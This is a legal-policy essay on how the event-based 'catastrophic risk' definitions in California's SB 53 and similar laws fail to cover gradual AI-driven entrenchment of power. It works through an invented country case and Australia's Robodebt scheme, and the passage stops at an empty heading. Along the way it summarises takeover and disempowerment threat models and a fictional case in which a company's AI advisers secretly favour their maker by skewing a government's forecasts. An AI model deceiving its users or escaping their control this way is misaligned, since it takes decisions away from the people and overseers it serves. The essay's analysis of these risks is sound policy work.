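# Event-based harm definitions and the gradual entrenchment of power in AI risk law

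## What the laws define and what gradual entrenchment means

Frontier AI laws put safety duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most computationally expensive general-purpose AI models. Legislators have tied most of those duties to a defined harm, usually called "catastrophic risk". Nearly all the definitions are event-based, meaning they require an identifiable occurrence, usually with a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Examples include a pathogen that kills hundreds of people after a model helped to design it and a cyberattack that wrecks a power grid. Some researchers worry at least as much about the gradual entrenchment of power, in which control shifts slowly to one actor or a small group until others can hardly contest or reverse the shift. This harm involves no such occurrence, and every step may be lawful. Whether a law can cover it depends on the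 law's triggers, the conditions that activate a duty, a review or a power.

### What a harm definition does

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and legislators elsewhere have since copied it. The act defines a catastrophic risk as, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in property damage (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

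Nearly everything else in the Act depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, covering its capability thresholds, its mitigations and how it decides whether to release a model. It must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a model. Every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, which are mostly catastrophic risks that have materialised, or security failures and losses of control that injured somebody. It may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk.

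The definition therefore limits what a company has to look for. If a developer noticed that a tax authority could no longer function without its model, SB 53 would not require the developer to assess that dependence, mention it in a report or tell the Office of Emergency Services, and the Act's ban on misleading statements would not cover statements about it.

The Act uses a different kind of test to decide who must look for catastrophic risk. A company becomes a frontier developer by training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue. These are structural triggers, which an actor meets through its position, such as its size, its market share or the lack of substitutes for what it sells. They apply without proof that the company has harmed anyone. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year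 to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but it has no such duty for the definition of catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act originally had its own harm term. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that amendments in March 2026 replaced it with California's. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026 with a definition that Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls "virtually identical" to the other two. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on January 1, 2027. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the draft keeps the death and dollar thresholds but drops the words "single incident". The U.S. House of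 Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced in July, includes those words.

Developers' own testing has a similar focus. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) examines six risks and notes that frontier laboratories typically base their capability assessments on three of them: weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and sudden loss of control. Gradual loss of control is among the other three.

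### Sudden and slow paths

Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes two ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity cannot recover. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is abrupt, with a superintelligent system that has the wrong goal taking over computers, factories and power grids faster than anyone can respond. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions, markets and public trust, until a "triggering event" causes a collapse that a healthier society might have survived. Kasirzadeh compares these disruptions to greenhouse gas emissions, none of which matters much on its own.

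The illustration is set in 2040. Manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance, job losses and rights violations have worn society down for years, and then an AI-driven cyberattack knocks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and regional conflicts grow into wars. This slow path therefore still ends in a very large event. An attack on that scale would exceed California's figures many times over, and a developer might well have to assess the risk of its model carrying one out. An event-based definition leaves out the preceding years of decline, which are the reason nobody can recover from the attack.

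In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a path to human disempowerment that need not end in a shock. They first ask why states and economies serve people even as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The rest, which Kulveit and colleagues think may matter more, is that these systems have never been able to run without people. A government needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. If it treats them badly enough, they stop cooperating, and some can refuse an order or apply a harsh rule gently. It is hard to see how much this need for cooperation protects people, because no state has ever done without it.

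AI could remove the state's need for its citizens' taxes and labor. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care whether citizens are educated or content, and an automated police force has no officers who could refuse an order. Firms and governments would still hand work over to AI, because they would otherwise fall behind competitors that did. Problems in one system also spread to others. Companies that profit from automation spend some of the profit on lobbying, and a state that replaces lost wages with its own payments gains economic leverage over citizens who used to have some over it. None of this requires a conspiracy by humans or AI systems. In the milder version that Kulveit and colleagues describe, elections continue, but voters have less and less effect on what the government does. Crime and petty corruption may fall and services may improve, in which case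 a count of deaths and financial losses would show progress.

Much of the historical support for the part of the argument about states comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and tend to answer less to citizens they do not need to tax. The pattern has exceptions, such as Norway, which was a settled democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The comparison gives some reason to expect pressure on institutions, but much less reason to think that institutions always give way or that the result is permanent. Permanence is the most speculative part of the argument.

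Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts contain only feedback that makes things worse. In them, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often organised against new technologies or turned them to other uses. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether humans would notice and coordinate, and answer that the pressures on each system spill over into the others. A state trying to protect workers, for example, would face lobbying from the firms replacing them. Jedlička is probably right that the slide would meet resistance, but people need something to resist, such as a scandal, a court case or a published number. A slow and lawful shift produces few of these, and a statute that doesn't require anyone to record the shift won't produce more. If anything, the objection makes the choice of legal trigger more important,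 since a trigger could give people an occasion to resist.

### Who ends up with the power

Entrenchment of power has a beneficiary, whereas in disempowerment as Kulveit and colleagues use the term, people lose influence and perhaps no human gains it. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, defines the extreme case of entrenchment by three conditions. First, AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, which the paper defines, following Max Weber, as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours even when others resist. Second, the actor or group uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

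The definition covers coups as well as gradual gains in power. Acquisition can be slow, as when one laboratory's lead grows year by year, or instantaneous, as when somebody hacks the systems or seizes control of them. For entrenchment, Stead and Hobbs list ways the old sources of resistance might disappear. Rulers have always needed generals, officials or a board to carry out their wishes, and loyal AI systems could replace them. Workers and soldiers lose their bargaining power when machines do their jobs. A society may become unable to function without particular AI systems, or have no alternatives left.

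This definition describes the harm clearly enough, but read literally it would be nearly useless as a legal trigger, because by the time all three parts hold, nobody has the power to enforce the law. A legislature could instead regulate the foreseeable risk of the harm, as California did. Someone would then have to judge, when looking at one contract renewal or one unfilled post, whether entrenchment years later is foreseeable, even though no single renewal has much effect.

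Gradual entrenchment has three main forms, which overlap. One is the AI-run institution, a public or private body in which AI systems make or carry out most of the decisions that staff used to make. The worry is that few people are left inside to object. In a benefits office with ten thousand caseworkers, some will notice that a new rule is leaving families without food, and will complain, stall or resign. Far fewer people would do so if the office had only fifty engineers. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), each handover of decisions to AI may be reasonable on its own, since the system may look more capable or more reliable, but together the handovers weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise objectives.

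Single-provider dependence means that an institution cannot do its work without one supplier's AI systems. Stead and Hobbs warn that a company in that position may dictate terms and resist regulation. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives a fictional example in which a company called Apex supplies a powerful government council with its security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes to block a merger that Apex wants, the council's economic models forecast collapse, and the proposal is quietly dropped. Apex's systems secretly favour it, but a real supplier might not need to cheat, because an official who knows that tax collection stops if the contract lapses will hesitate to take the supplier to court. Hadshar also lists forces that work against such dependence, such as strong commercial competition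 and cheaper ways to build good models, and these could quite possibly keep several suppliers in business.

Checks and balances erode when courts, auditors, legislatures and oversight bodies lose the ability to stop the people in power. This is called democratic backsliding when officeholders bring it about themselves, step by step, and it has often happened without AI. AI might add to the problem because, as Hadshar argues, the existing checks date from a world that runs on human labour. For example, an ombudsman's office with twenty lawyers can look into a few hundred complaints about caseworkers, but it cannot do much to check ten million automated decisions.

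### An invented case

All three forms occur in the following invented case. Each year, a democratic country lets AI systems make more of its decisions about welfare benefits, tax assessments and public procurement. Ministries buy the systems under the ordinary rules. Oversight posts fall vacant, and the people responsible are slow to fill them. Staff who know how to do the work by hand retire or leave.

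| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decisions made by AI without human review | 10% | 25% | 45% | 70% | 85% |
| Largest provider's share of those AI systems | 35% | 50% | 65% | 80% | 90% |
| Vacant oversight posts, out of 12 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Staff able to do the work by hand | 40,000 | 30,000 | 18,000 | 7,000 | 2,000 |

Every step is lawful. Nobody dies, and no property suffers damage.

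No single year stands out in any row, but the rows are more revealing in combination. If the largest provider's systems handle a proportionate share of the decisions, that company's software alone decides 3.5 percent of all cases in year 1, about 29 percent in year 3, 56 percent in year 4 and 76.5 percent in year 5. Returning to manual work also becomes harder. In year 1, 40,000 people handle the 90 percent of decisions that AI does not make alone. At that pace, the 18,000 people left in year 3 could do about 40 percent of the work by hand, and the 2,000 left in year 5 could do about 4.5 percent. These estimates are rough, since caseloads change and a state can hire and train staff, but training tens of thousands of caseworkers takes years, and benefits are due every month.

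On Stead and Hobbs's definition, this country probably doesn't count as a case of entrenched power, even in year 5. The provider has a great deal of potential power and the dependence is hard to undo, but nothing in the figures shows that anyone has used that power against the majority. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sets a similarly high bar for permanent disempowerment, which requires that no realistic means of restoring people's influence remains. A determined parliament could still rebuild the service at great cost. A minister could fairly call the change a successful modernisation, since payments may arrive sooner and with fewer errors. But in year 5 the country relies on the good behaviour of one company, and only three of the country's twelve oversight posts are filled. If abuse began then, most of the means of correcting it would already be gone.

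An event-based definition puts nobody under a duty at any point in the five years, because there are no deaths or damage to count. Legislators can use other kinds of trigger. An open standard is a legal test with no numerical threshold, such as "undermine democratic institutions", which a court or regulator applies by judgement. An indicator-based trigger takes effect when one or more measured quantities pass a set level or rate of change, and any row of the table could supply such a quantity. A structural trigger, the kind SB 53 already uses to pick out developers, would apply because of the provider's market share or the lack of a substitute, whether or not the provider had done any harm. A control-based trigger depends on who can direct a system or an institution, or on a change in who can. The table has no row for this, so its figures would stay the same if the provider changed hands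 in year 4 or a minister gained sole authority over the rules that the systems apply.

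## How an event-based definition is applied, element by element

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in one sentence followed by three exclusions. A risk must meet every part of that sentence and fall outside the exclusions. Applying the definition to the invented country requires assuming that the country enacted SB 53 word for word, with "federal government" meaning its own national government, and that its largest provider is a frontier developer with enough revenue to be subject to the heavier duties.

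### Risk, developer and contribution

The definition begins with "a foreseeable and material risk", so a developer can owe an assessment before anyone is hurt. "Foreseeable" means the developer could see the harm coming, and "material" means the risk is large enough to matter. The Act doesn't set a probability for either term. New York uses the same phrase, and Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* notes that the two terms give companies flexibility.

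The foreseen harm has to be death, injury or property damage. A provider that plans to raise its share of the government's AI systems from 35 percent to 90 percent can easily foresee dependence, and has presumably written down a forecast of its market share, but that forecast does not count. The case therefore fails the foreseeability element for most purposes, though perhaps not all, because by year 5 the provider could foresee that a month-long outage would leave many families without money and that some of them would fall ill.

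The risk must also come from the developer's own "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. Deployment means making the model available to a third party, so licensing it to a ministry counts. But only one of the four rows in the invented case's table, the provider's share, describes something the provider did. Ministries decided how many cases would go without human review, let the oversight posts stay vacant, and let the experienced staff leave.

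The second assumption also matters, because a government's largest supplier may be a systems integrator, which builds products on other companies' models, or may use models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Such a firm could run 90 percent of the state's AI systems and have no duties under SB 53. If it builds on a frontier model, the duties stay with that model's developer, which may know little about how much a tax office relies on it.

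Next, the developer's conduct must "materially contribute" to the harm, though it need not be the only or main cause. Deciding whether a contribution is material means comparing what happened with what would have happened otherwise, and the Act doesn't specify the baseline for that comparison. The final text of the RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) preserves a developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible. In the invented country, the provider could blame the ministry that signed the contracts or the people who failed to fill the oversight posts, with some justification in both cases.

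The choice of baseline affects a slow case more than a sudden one. Without AI, the ministries could do nearly all the work by hand in year 1 and almost none in year 5. If the model is always compared with what the ministries could currently do without it, it looks more beneficial every year because that ability is shrinking. Legislators could fix the baseline at year 1, but in year 15 they would have to justify comparing the model with a workforce that retired long ago.

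### Counting people and dollars

The Act counts deaths and serious injuries together, so 51 serious injuries and no deaths would be enough. It does not define a serious injury. The alternative test requires more than $1 billion in damage to property, which can be "tangible or intangible" and so plausibly includes bank balances and trade secrets as well as buildings. AGORA's copy of the Act also excludes losses in the value of equity, so a fall in share prices does not count, however much investors lose.

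The invented country scores zero on both branches in all five years, even though some of its losses can be priced. If it costs $50,000 to recruit and train a caseworker, replacing the 38,000 who left would cost $1.9 billion, nearly twice the threshold. But that is the cost of regaining an ability, and a court would probably not call it damage to property, because the state never owned its caseworkers' skills.

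The harm must also arise from "a single incident", another term the Act leaves undefined. A court could identify incidents by cause, so that one faulty update is one incident however many people it affects, or by effect, so that each person's loss is a separate incident. Suppose that in year 4 an update to the provider's software stops a payment of $1,200 to each of a million households. The court would find one incident with a loss of $1.2 billion if it counted by cause, but a million incidents of $1,200 each if it counted by effect.

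On the first reading, the update might pass the numerical test if an unpaid benefit counts as a loss of property. It arguably does, because American constitutional law has treated some welfare entitlements as a form of property since the Supreme Court decided *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970. But that case concerned the right to a hearing, and a court might not apply the idea to SB 53.

### Listed conduct and exclusions

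Even on the generous reading, the faulty update fails the next part of the definition, which requires a frontier model to do one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

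The statute's wording on oversight fits the invented country, where by year 5 AI systems make 85 percent of decisions without human review. But under the statute, a lack of oversight counts only when it accompanies an attack or one of the listed crimes. Wrongly refusing someone a benefit isn't theft, because theft requires an intention to take what belongs to someone else. A system could therefore make ten million unreviewed mistakes without committing any of the listed crimes.

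Evasion of control seems a closer fit, but it would be a stretch to call this evasion. The ministry is a "user" and by year 5 has few people left who understand the work, but it handed over control through ordinary purchases, and the model did not escape from anybody.

Hadshar's fictional company Apex, whose AI advisers secretly favour their maker, comes closer to meeting the definition. The advisers escape the control of the government using them while obeying the company that built them, and the statute's wording, "frontier developer or user", suggests that escaping one is enough. But the definition also requires the same incident to cause a minimum amount of harm. The scheme's only result was that the president dropped a proposal to block a merger, so nobody was injured and no property was lost. The faulty update might cause enough harm, but it doesn't involve the required conduct.

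SB 53 has one category of reportable incident that requires no victims, in which a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. This doesn't cover Apex either, because the deception must be against the developer and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The 50-person and billion-dollar thresholds therefore apply here too.

The three exclusions come last. Two have little bearing on the invented country. One excludes risks from information already publicly accessible in much the same form, and the other excludes harm that a model caused in combination with other software, if the model's contribution was not material. The third, for "lawful activity of the federal government", would exclude nearly the whole case, because the ministries bought their systems under the ordinary rules and no law required them to keep their clerks. Even if the outage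 in year 5 were foreseeable and deadly, the provider could argue that the risk came from the government's lawful decision to automate. A critic could reply that the provider's deployment is a separate activity. It is unclear from the text which of them is right.

California's exclusion, read literally, covers only the federal government, so it would not cover a state tax office. It was a late addition, listed with the exclusions for public information and equity value in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's September 2025 analysis of how amendments had narrowed the bill. Under another provision, no part of the Act applies where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. A national ministry might therefore override some of its supplier's duties through the terms of its purchase contract.

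The definition also limits which warnings the law protects. SB 53 protects employees responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents when they report, among other things, a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. In this part of the Act, the definition covers any foundation model, meaning a general-purpose model trained on broad data, whether or not it is at the frontier, but it keeps the casualty and damage thresholds and the single-incident requirement. This provision would therefore not protect an engineer at the hypothetical provider who warned the attorney general that the tax authority could no longer work without the company's product. Other whistleblower law might, but much of it concerns illegal conduct, and the provider in this example has broken no law.

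### New York and Illinois

New York's definition matches California's on every element discussed above, including the exclusions and the rule about equity. Neither New York's law nor Illinois's is in force yet, so no developer has had to apply either. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, Illinois uses the same figures, requires a single incident and covers the same kinds of conduct, though the summary lists fraud among the crimes where California and New York have "theft by false pretense". The invented case does not meet the definition in any of the three states, for the same reasons.

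New York and California differ in the provisions around the definition. New York excludes governmental bodies from its definition of "person," so a state agency that trained its own frontier model would not be a frontier developer. This would matter for an AI-run institution that had built its own systems. But New York gives the office that administers its law more discretion than California gives its Department of Technology. From 2028 the office must report every year on developments relevant to the law and recommend any changes, which could include a new definition of catastrophic risk. It may also consider additional reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. A regulator worried about dependence could try to use that power, although a developer would surely object that the article concerns only catastrophic risk.

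New York also requires large frontier developers to file a statement of who owns them and to renew it when ownership of the model changes. This duty doesn't depend on any forecast of harm, so if the invented provider got a new owner in year 4, the office would at least learn the owner's name. But while a privately held company must list everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more, a publicly traded one must list only holders of 50 percent or more, and a shareholder can often control a publicly traded company with much less than half its shares.

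Illinois also requires an ownership statement, renewed annually, and from 2028 it adds yearly independent audits, which Wilson Sonsini (2026) calls a first for a state AI law. The auditors assess whether the developer complies with the Act, so they can find that it assessed catastrophic risk badly, but they have no reason to look into a dependence that the Act does not cover.

### Repairing the definition

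Lowering the numerical thresholds is the easiest repair to draft, and legislators have already done it. An earlier version of SB 53, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed in mid-2025, set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 100 people. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) compares the two laws and shows that New York's original definition of "critical harm" also began at 100. Both states ended up at more than 50 people. Lowering the threshold to ten people, or to $50 million, would cover smaller attacks and accidents, and might cover a slow campaign of fraud sooner. No threshold above zero would cover the invented country, because its count is zero.

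The Great American AI Act goes further by deleting "single incident". Suppose criminals used AI agents to steal $5,000 from each of 250,000 people over two years. On the stricter reading of "incident", these would count as 250,000 small thefts under SB 53. Without the phrase, the losses would add up to $1.25 billion. This is an improvement for harms made up of many small ones, but only if there are separate harms to add up. The deletion also doesn't change the list of conduct, so the million missed payments would still not count, because they were a mistake.

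If legislators also dropped the list and told developers to add up losses over time, whatever caused them, much would depend on the method of adding, as it did in Australia's Robodebt scheme. From 2015, the government compared the earnings welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with the annual income in their tax records. Where the two didn't match, the system often spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and demanded back any benefits that the average seemed to rule out. A student who worked all summer and properly claimed benefits in the winter could get a bill. The scheme used a simple average, not frontier AI, and applied it automatically to hundreds of thousands of people. The comparison with AI law extends only to the method of adding.

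When he approved a class action settlement in 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The average debt was around A$4,000, which could ruin a person on benefits but would be too small for a statute about catastrophes to cover.

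In US dollars, the government demanded about $1.2 billion and collected about $500 million. A law with a billion-dollar threshold would therefore cover the scheme only if harm were measured by the amount demanded. The amount people had still lost after refunds was much smaller. The period over which harm is measured also matters, since the total for any single year might not come near $1 billion. Even a "single incident" requirement might not have excluded Robodebt, because one policy and one formula produced all the debts, and a court that identified incidents by cause could treat the whole scheme as one incident.

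Harm to people is harder to total than financial loss. A royal commission, which reported in 2023 and condemned the scheme as neither fair nor legal, heard from the families of people who had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices. Anyone applying a threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries would have to decide which deaths the notices had contributed to, and whether years of severe anxiety count as a serious injury. The commission also found that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that this kind of averaging did not fit the legislation, but the government went on using it until late 2019. A developer relying on an exclusion for lawful government activity during those years would have depended on a legal view that turned out to be wrong.

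Robodebt's victims received letters, and they could complain, sue and talk to journalists. Such evidence and complaints are much rarer in the invented country, but its losses can still be added up. Suppose its offices make 20 million decisions a year, and the AI systems wrongly withhold $500 in one of every hundred decisions they make. Applied to the table, these figures give losses of $10 million in year 1, rising to $85 million in year 5, and $235 million in all. At the year-5 rate, the total would pass $1 billion in year 15, a decade after the country had become dependent on one company.

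If human caseworkers had made the same mistake slightly more often, in 1.5 of every hundred decisions, they would have wrongly withheld $150 million a year, and the total would have passed $1 billion in year 7. A law that adds up gross losses would therefore flag the old civil service long before the automated one. A law that subtracted the human baseline would work even less well, because every year of automation would count as a saving. Legislators could change the date by choosing a different error rate, but the total would still measure the quality of decisions, which may well improve as the country loses the ability to make them without the provider.

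Counting economic loss as well as property comes closest to addressing the worry about entrenched power. Suppose the provider knows by year 4 that the ministries can't leave, and starts charging them an extra $300 million a year. Nothing is damaged and nobody's property is taken, but the state pays an extra $1.2 billion over four years. The law would cover this if it counted economic loss and added the years together. It should cover this, because the provider is using its power over its customer to raise prices.

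Ordinary commerce often causes economic loss, such as when a developer's product puts a rival out of business or a firm replaces its call centre with software. To keep the law from treating ordinary competition as a catastrophe, legislators would have to separate wrongful losses from the rest, perhaps by asking whether the customer had a real alternative. That question is about the provider's position, and once a court has answered it, the billion-dollar figure adds very little. The law would also still miss a provider that kept its prices low and used its position to influence policy instead.

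Deaths and dollars can be added up in a way that control over an institution cannot. Two thefts of $5,000 make a loss of $10,000, whoever the victims were. But if one of twelve oversight posts is vacant, the other eleven can probably cover the work, while if eleven are already vacant, losing the twelfth may end oversight altogether. It also matters who gains the control that the ministry loses. If software decides 76.5 percent of a country's cases, the ministry has less control when only the provider can inspect and change the software than when the ministry can, yet the percentage is the same. The $1.9 billion cost of replacing the caseworkers is perhaps the best available price for the loss, but the same loss of control would cost less in a country with lower wages.

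It might help to measure how long a loss of control lasts as well as how severe it is. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades losses of control over AI systems on both. It distinguishes deviation, the mildest grade, from bounded loss of control, which people could still reverse with difficulty, and strict loss of control, which they could not. SB 53 doesn't consider duration. A loss of control that lasts for decades doesn't meet its threshold unless it also causes casualties or damage, and an attack that kills 51 people meets it even if engineers shut the model down the same day.

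Persistence, at least, has a natural unit, the time it would take to regain control. If caseworkers worked at their year-1 pace, the invented country would need about 44,400 of them to handle everything by hand. If it could train 8,000 a year, returning to manual work would take about seven months from year 1, more than three years from year 3, and more than five years from year 5. This recovery time rises every year, even in years when nobody is harmed.

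Carrying this over into a harm definition raises two difficulties. First, Stix and colleagues are concerned with AI systems that people can no longer steer. The invented country's systems do what they are told, so on that scale the country may not have lost control at all. Second, a long recovery time can be harmless. A modern tax authority could not go back to paper ledgers within five years either, and hardly anyone regards that as a loss of power, because ministers, courts and auditors can still correct the people who run the computers. A recovery time for caseworkers does not measure whether ministers, courts and auditors could still do this in the invented country, where nine of the twelve oversight posts are empty.

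## Why legislatures define AI catastrophe by events

Legislators who regulate AI companies have good reasons to define the harm by deaths and dollar losses. A company has to know in advance what the law requires, and American courts can strike down a law that is too vague to follow, though they are more lenient when the penalty is only a fine. An engineer, a lawyer and a judge will read "more than 50 people" in much the same way, but they could easily disagree about when a product starts to "undermine democratic institutions", and their answers might change after an election.

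A company can also test for the harms on California's list before it releases a model, for example by checking whether the model gives useful help with a pathogen or breaks into a network. No laboratory test would show whether a model will leave a tax office unable to work without it, because that depends on what the government does over the next five years. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter California bill, in 2024, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe but objected that the bill lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Anyone who asks for that kind of evidence will tend to favour harms that show up in tests.

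Events are also easier to prove in court than slow shifts. An incident has a date, victims and computer logs. In a case about a slow shift, lawyers would argue over which of many purchasing decisions mattered, and many of the witnesses would have retired. Free speech law is another obstacle to regulating slow shifts. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A law requiring companies to publish an opinion on whether their products harm democracy might fail for the same reason, although requiring them to report plain facts, such as market share, would be safer.

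These arguments are strongest against a law that punishes companies for causing harm. SB 53 mostly makes them assess risks and write reports, and a vague duty to write a report threatens a company much less than a vague prohibition does. But vague duties tend to produce vague reports. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a "barebones" framework in general terms. If a company can do that when the definition contains numbers, it could easily meet a duty to discuss harm to democracy with a page of general reassurances.

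### Rules and standards

Lawyers discuss this choice as one between rules and standards. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) gives the example of speed limits, where a ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. Kaplow distinguishes the two by when someone works out what the law requires. The legislature does this once for a rule, before anyone drives, whereas under a standard drivers have to guess and a court decides afterwards in each case. Rules are therefore worth the work of writing when the same situation comes up often, while standards suit situations that are rare or varied.

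Suppose a precise rule costs $10 million to write and $10,000 to apply each time, while a standard costs $1 million to write and $100,000 to apply. The rule becomes cheaper overall after 100 applications. Khan (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's policy proposals written for the Institute for Security and Technology. If each laboratory filed four assessments a year, reaching 100 would take five years, and the technology would have changed a great deal by then. With these invented costs and filing rates, cost gives little reason to prefer a rule for frontier AI.

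But courts make a standard clearer by applying it to cases. "Restraint of trade", a phrase in the main US antitrust law, passed in 1890, now has a fairly definite meaning because judges have spent more than a century deciding what it covers. Courts might hear only one case about AI and entrenched power in a decade, and it could come too late to help.

Legislators accept open standards elsewhere in the same bills. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill of July 2026, would have independent assessors judge whether the largest developers reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one where a model's anticipated benefits outweigh that risk. Senators negotiating a separate bill considered a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact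 Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Fair notice alone does not explain why lawmakers use open standards for how careful a company must be but insist on numbers mainly when defining which harms count.

### Officials, parties and existing law

A better explanation is distrust of the officials who would apply a broader test. They would have to decide who has too much power, and could use the test to punish a company that had refused a favour. Worse, the government might be entrenching its own power. A casualty threshold limits this kind of abuse because officials cannot treat three deaths as more than 50.

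The fear has some basis. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from an Anthropic model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it. Bullock objects that officials relied on powers designed for other purposes and gave the company no due process. A policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published the same month includes options for limiting such discretion, such as requiring an agency to sue before it restricts a model and letting it act only on listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. But the Commerce Department acted without any broad definition of catastrophe, so a narrow one would not have stopped it. The danger also depends on what a trigger activates, because an official can do much less damage with the power to order a published review than with the power to withdraw a product.

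Event-based definitions also make it easier for parties to agree. Politicians who accuse each other of threatening democracy can still vote together against engineered pandemics. Even campaigners for stricter AI law have kept to these shared concerns. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter in which a coalition asked the Senate for binding safety standards and mandatory independent audits (ARI 2026). The signatories include Common Cause and Issue One, which work on elections and money in politics, but the letter contains no requests about concentrated power.

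Defenders of narrow AI laws can also argue that antitrust, election and constitutional law already deal with power. Courts know these fields, and an AI safety office has no special expertise in them. Yet much of the gradual entrenchment in the invented country over five years would fall outside all three. US antitrust law punishes firms that gain or keep a monopoly by unfair means. A firm that gains a monopoly with a better product does not break the law, and the Supreme Court said in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that charging monopoly prices is not unlawful in itself. A provider whose share grows from 35 to 90 percent by winning ordinary tenders would therefore be acting legally, although antitrust authorities could stop it from buying its main rival. Election law covers votes and campaign money, and nobody in the country has interfered with either.

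Constitutional law mostly restrains governments, so it does little to limit a private supplier, and a citizen usually needs a concrete injury to sue. It also does little about vacancies in public bodies. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from US federal employees, had too few members to decide cases from January 2017 to March 2022. Employees could still file appeals, which piled up.

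### How SB 53 became narrower

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state board to oversee the industry. SB 53 dropped all of this and relied on disclosure. Amendments in the Assembly then narrowed it further. The first two version columns below come from analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

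| | Earlier versions of SB 53 | September 2025 version | Likely gain for companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm over time | "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | "single incident" | No adding up of losses over years |
| Financial harm | Damage to "rights in money or property" | Damage to, or loss of, property | Fewer purely financial claims |
| Cyberattacks | Model carries out an attack or assists in one | Model attacks without meaningful human oversight | No duty over help given to a human hacker |
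| Stolen model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if someone dies or is injured | Fewer reports |
| Assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summary to the state | Secrecy |
| Independent audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | Lower cost, less scrutiny |
| Updating who is covered | Attorney General makes regulations | Department of Technology makes recommendations | No change without a new law |
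| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million | Smaller fines |

The committee attributed the narrowing as a whole to "opposition concerns" without matching each change to a request, so the last column is an inference. The earlier bill had already passed the committee 10–0, which suggests that getting votes there was not the problem. According to the September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, two industry groups still opposed the bill after the changes and three others still wanted amendments, though some might not have had time to respond. Anthropic supported the bill, and Newsom signed it later that month. The concessions probably made his signature easier to get, but the record does not show which of them mattered.

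Deleting "scheme, or course of conduct" mattered most for slow harms. Suppose that Apex, the fictional company whose AI advisers secretly favour it, used them to pad government contracts by $400 million a year for three years. The earlier definition could have covered this, since the advisers evade their user's control and one scheme causes the state to lose $1.2 billion. For the final wording to cover it, a court would have to treat three years of padded contracts as a single incident. Neither version covers the invented country's slow, lawful dependence on its provider, because the provider's systems do none of the things on the list.

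### The template in 2026

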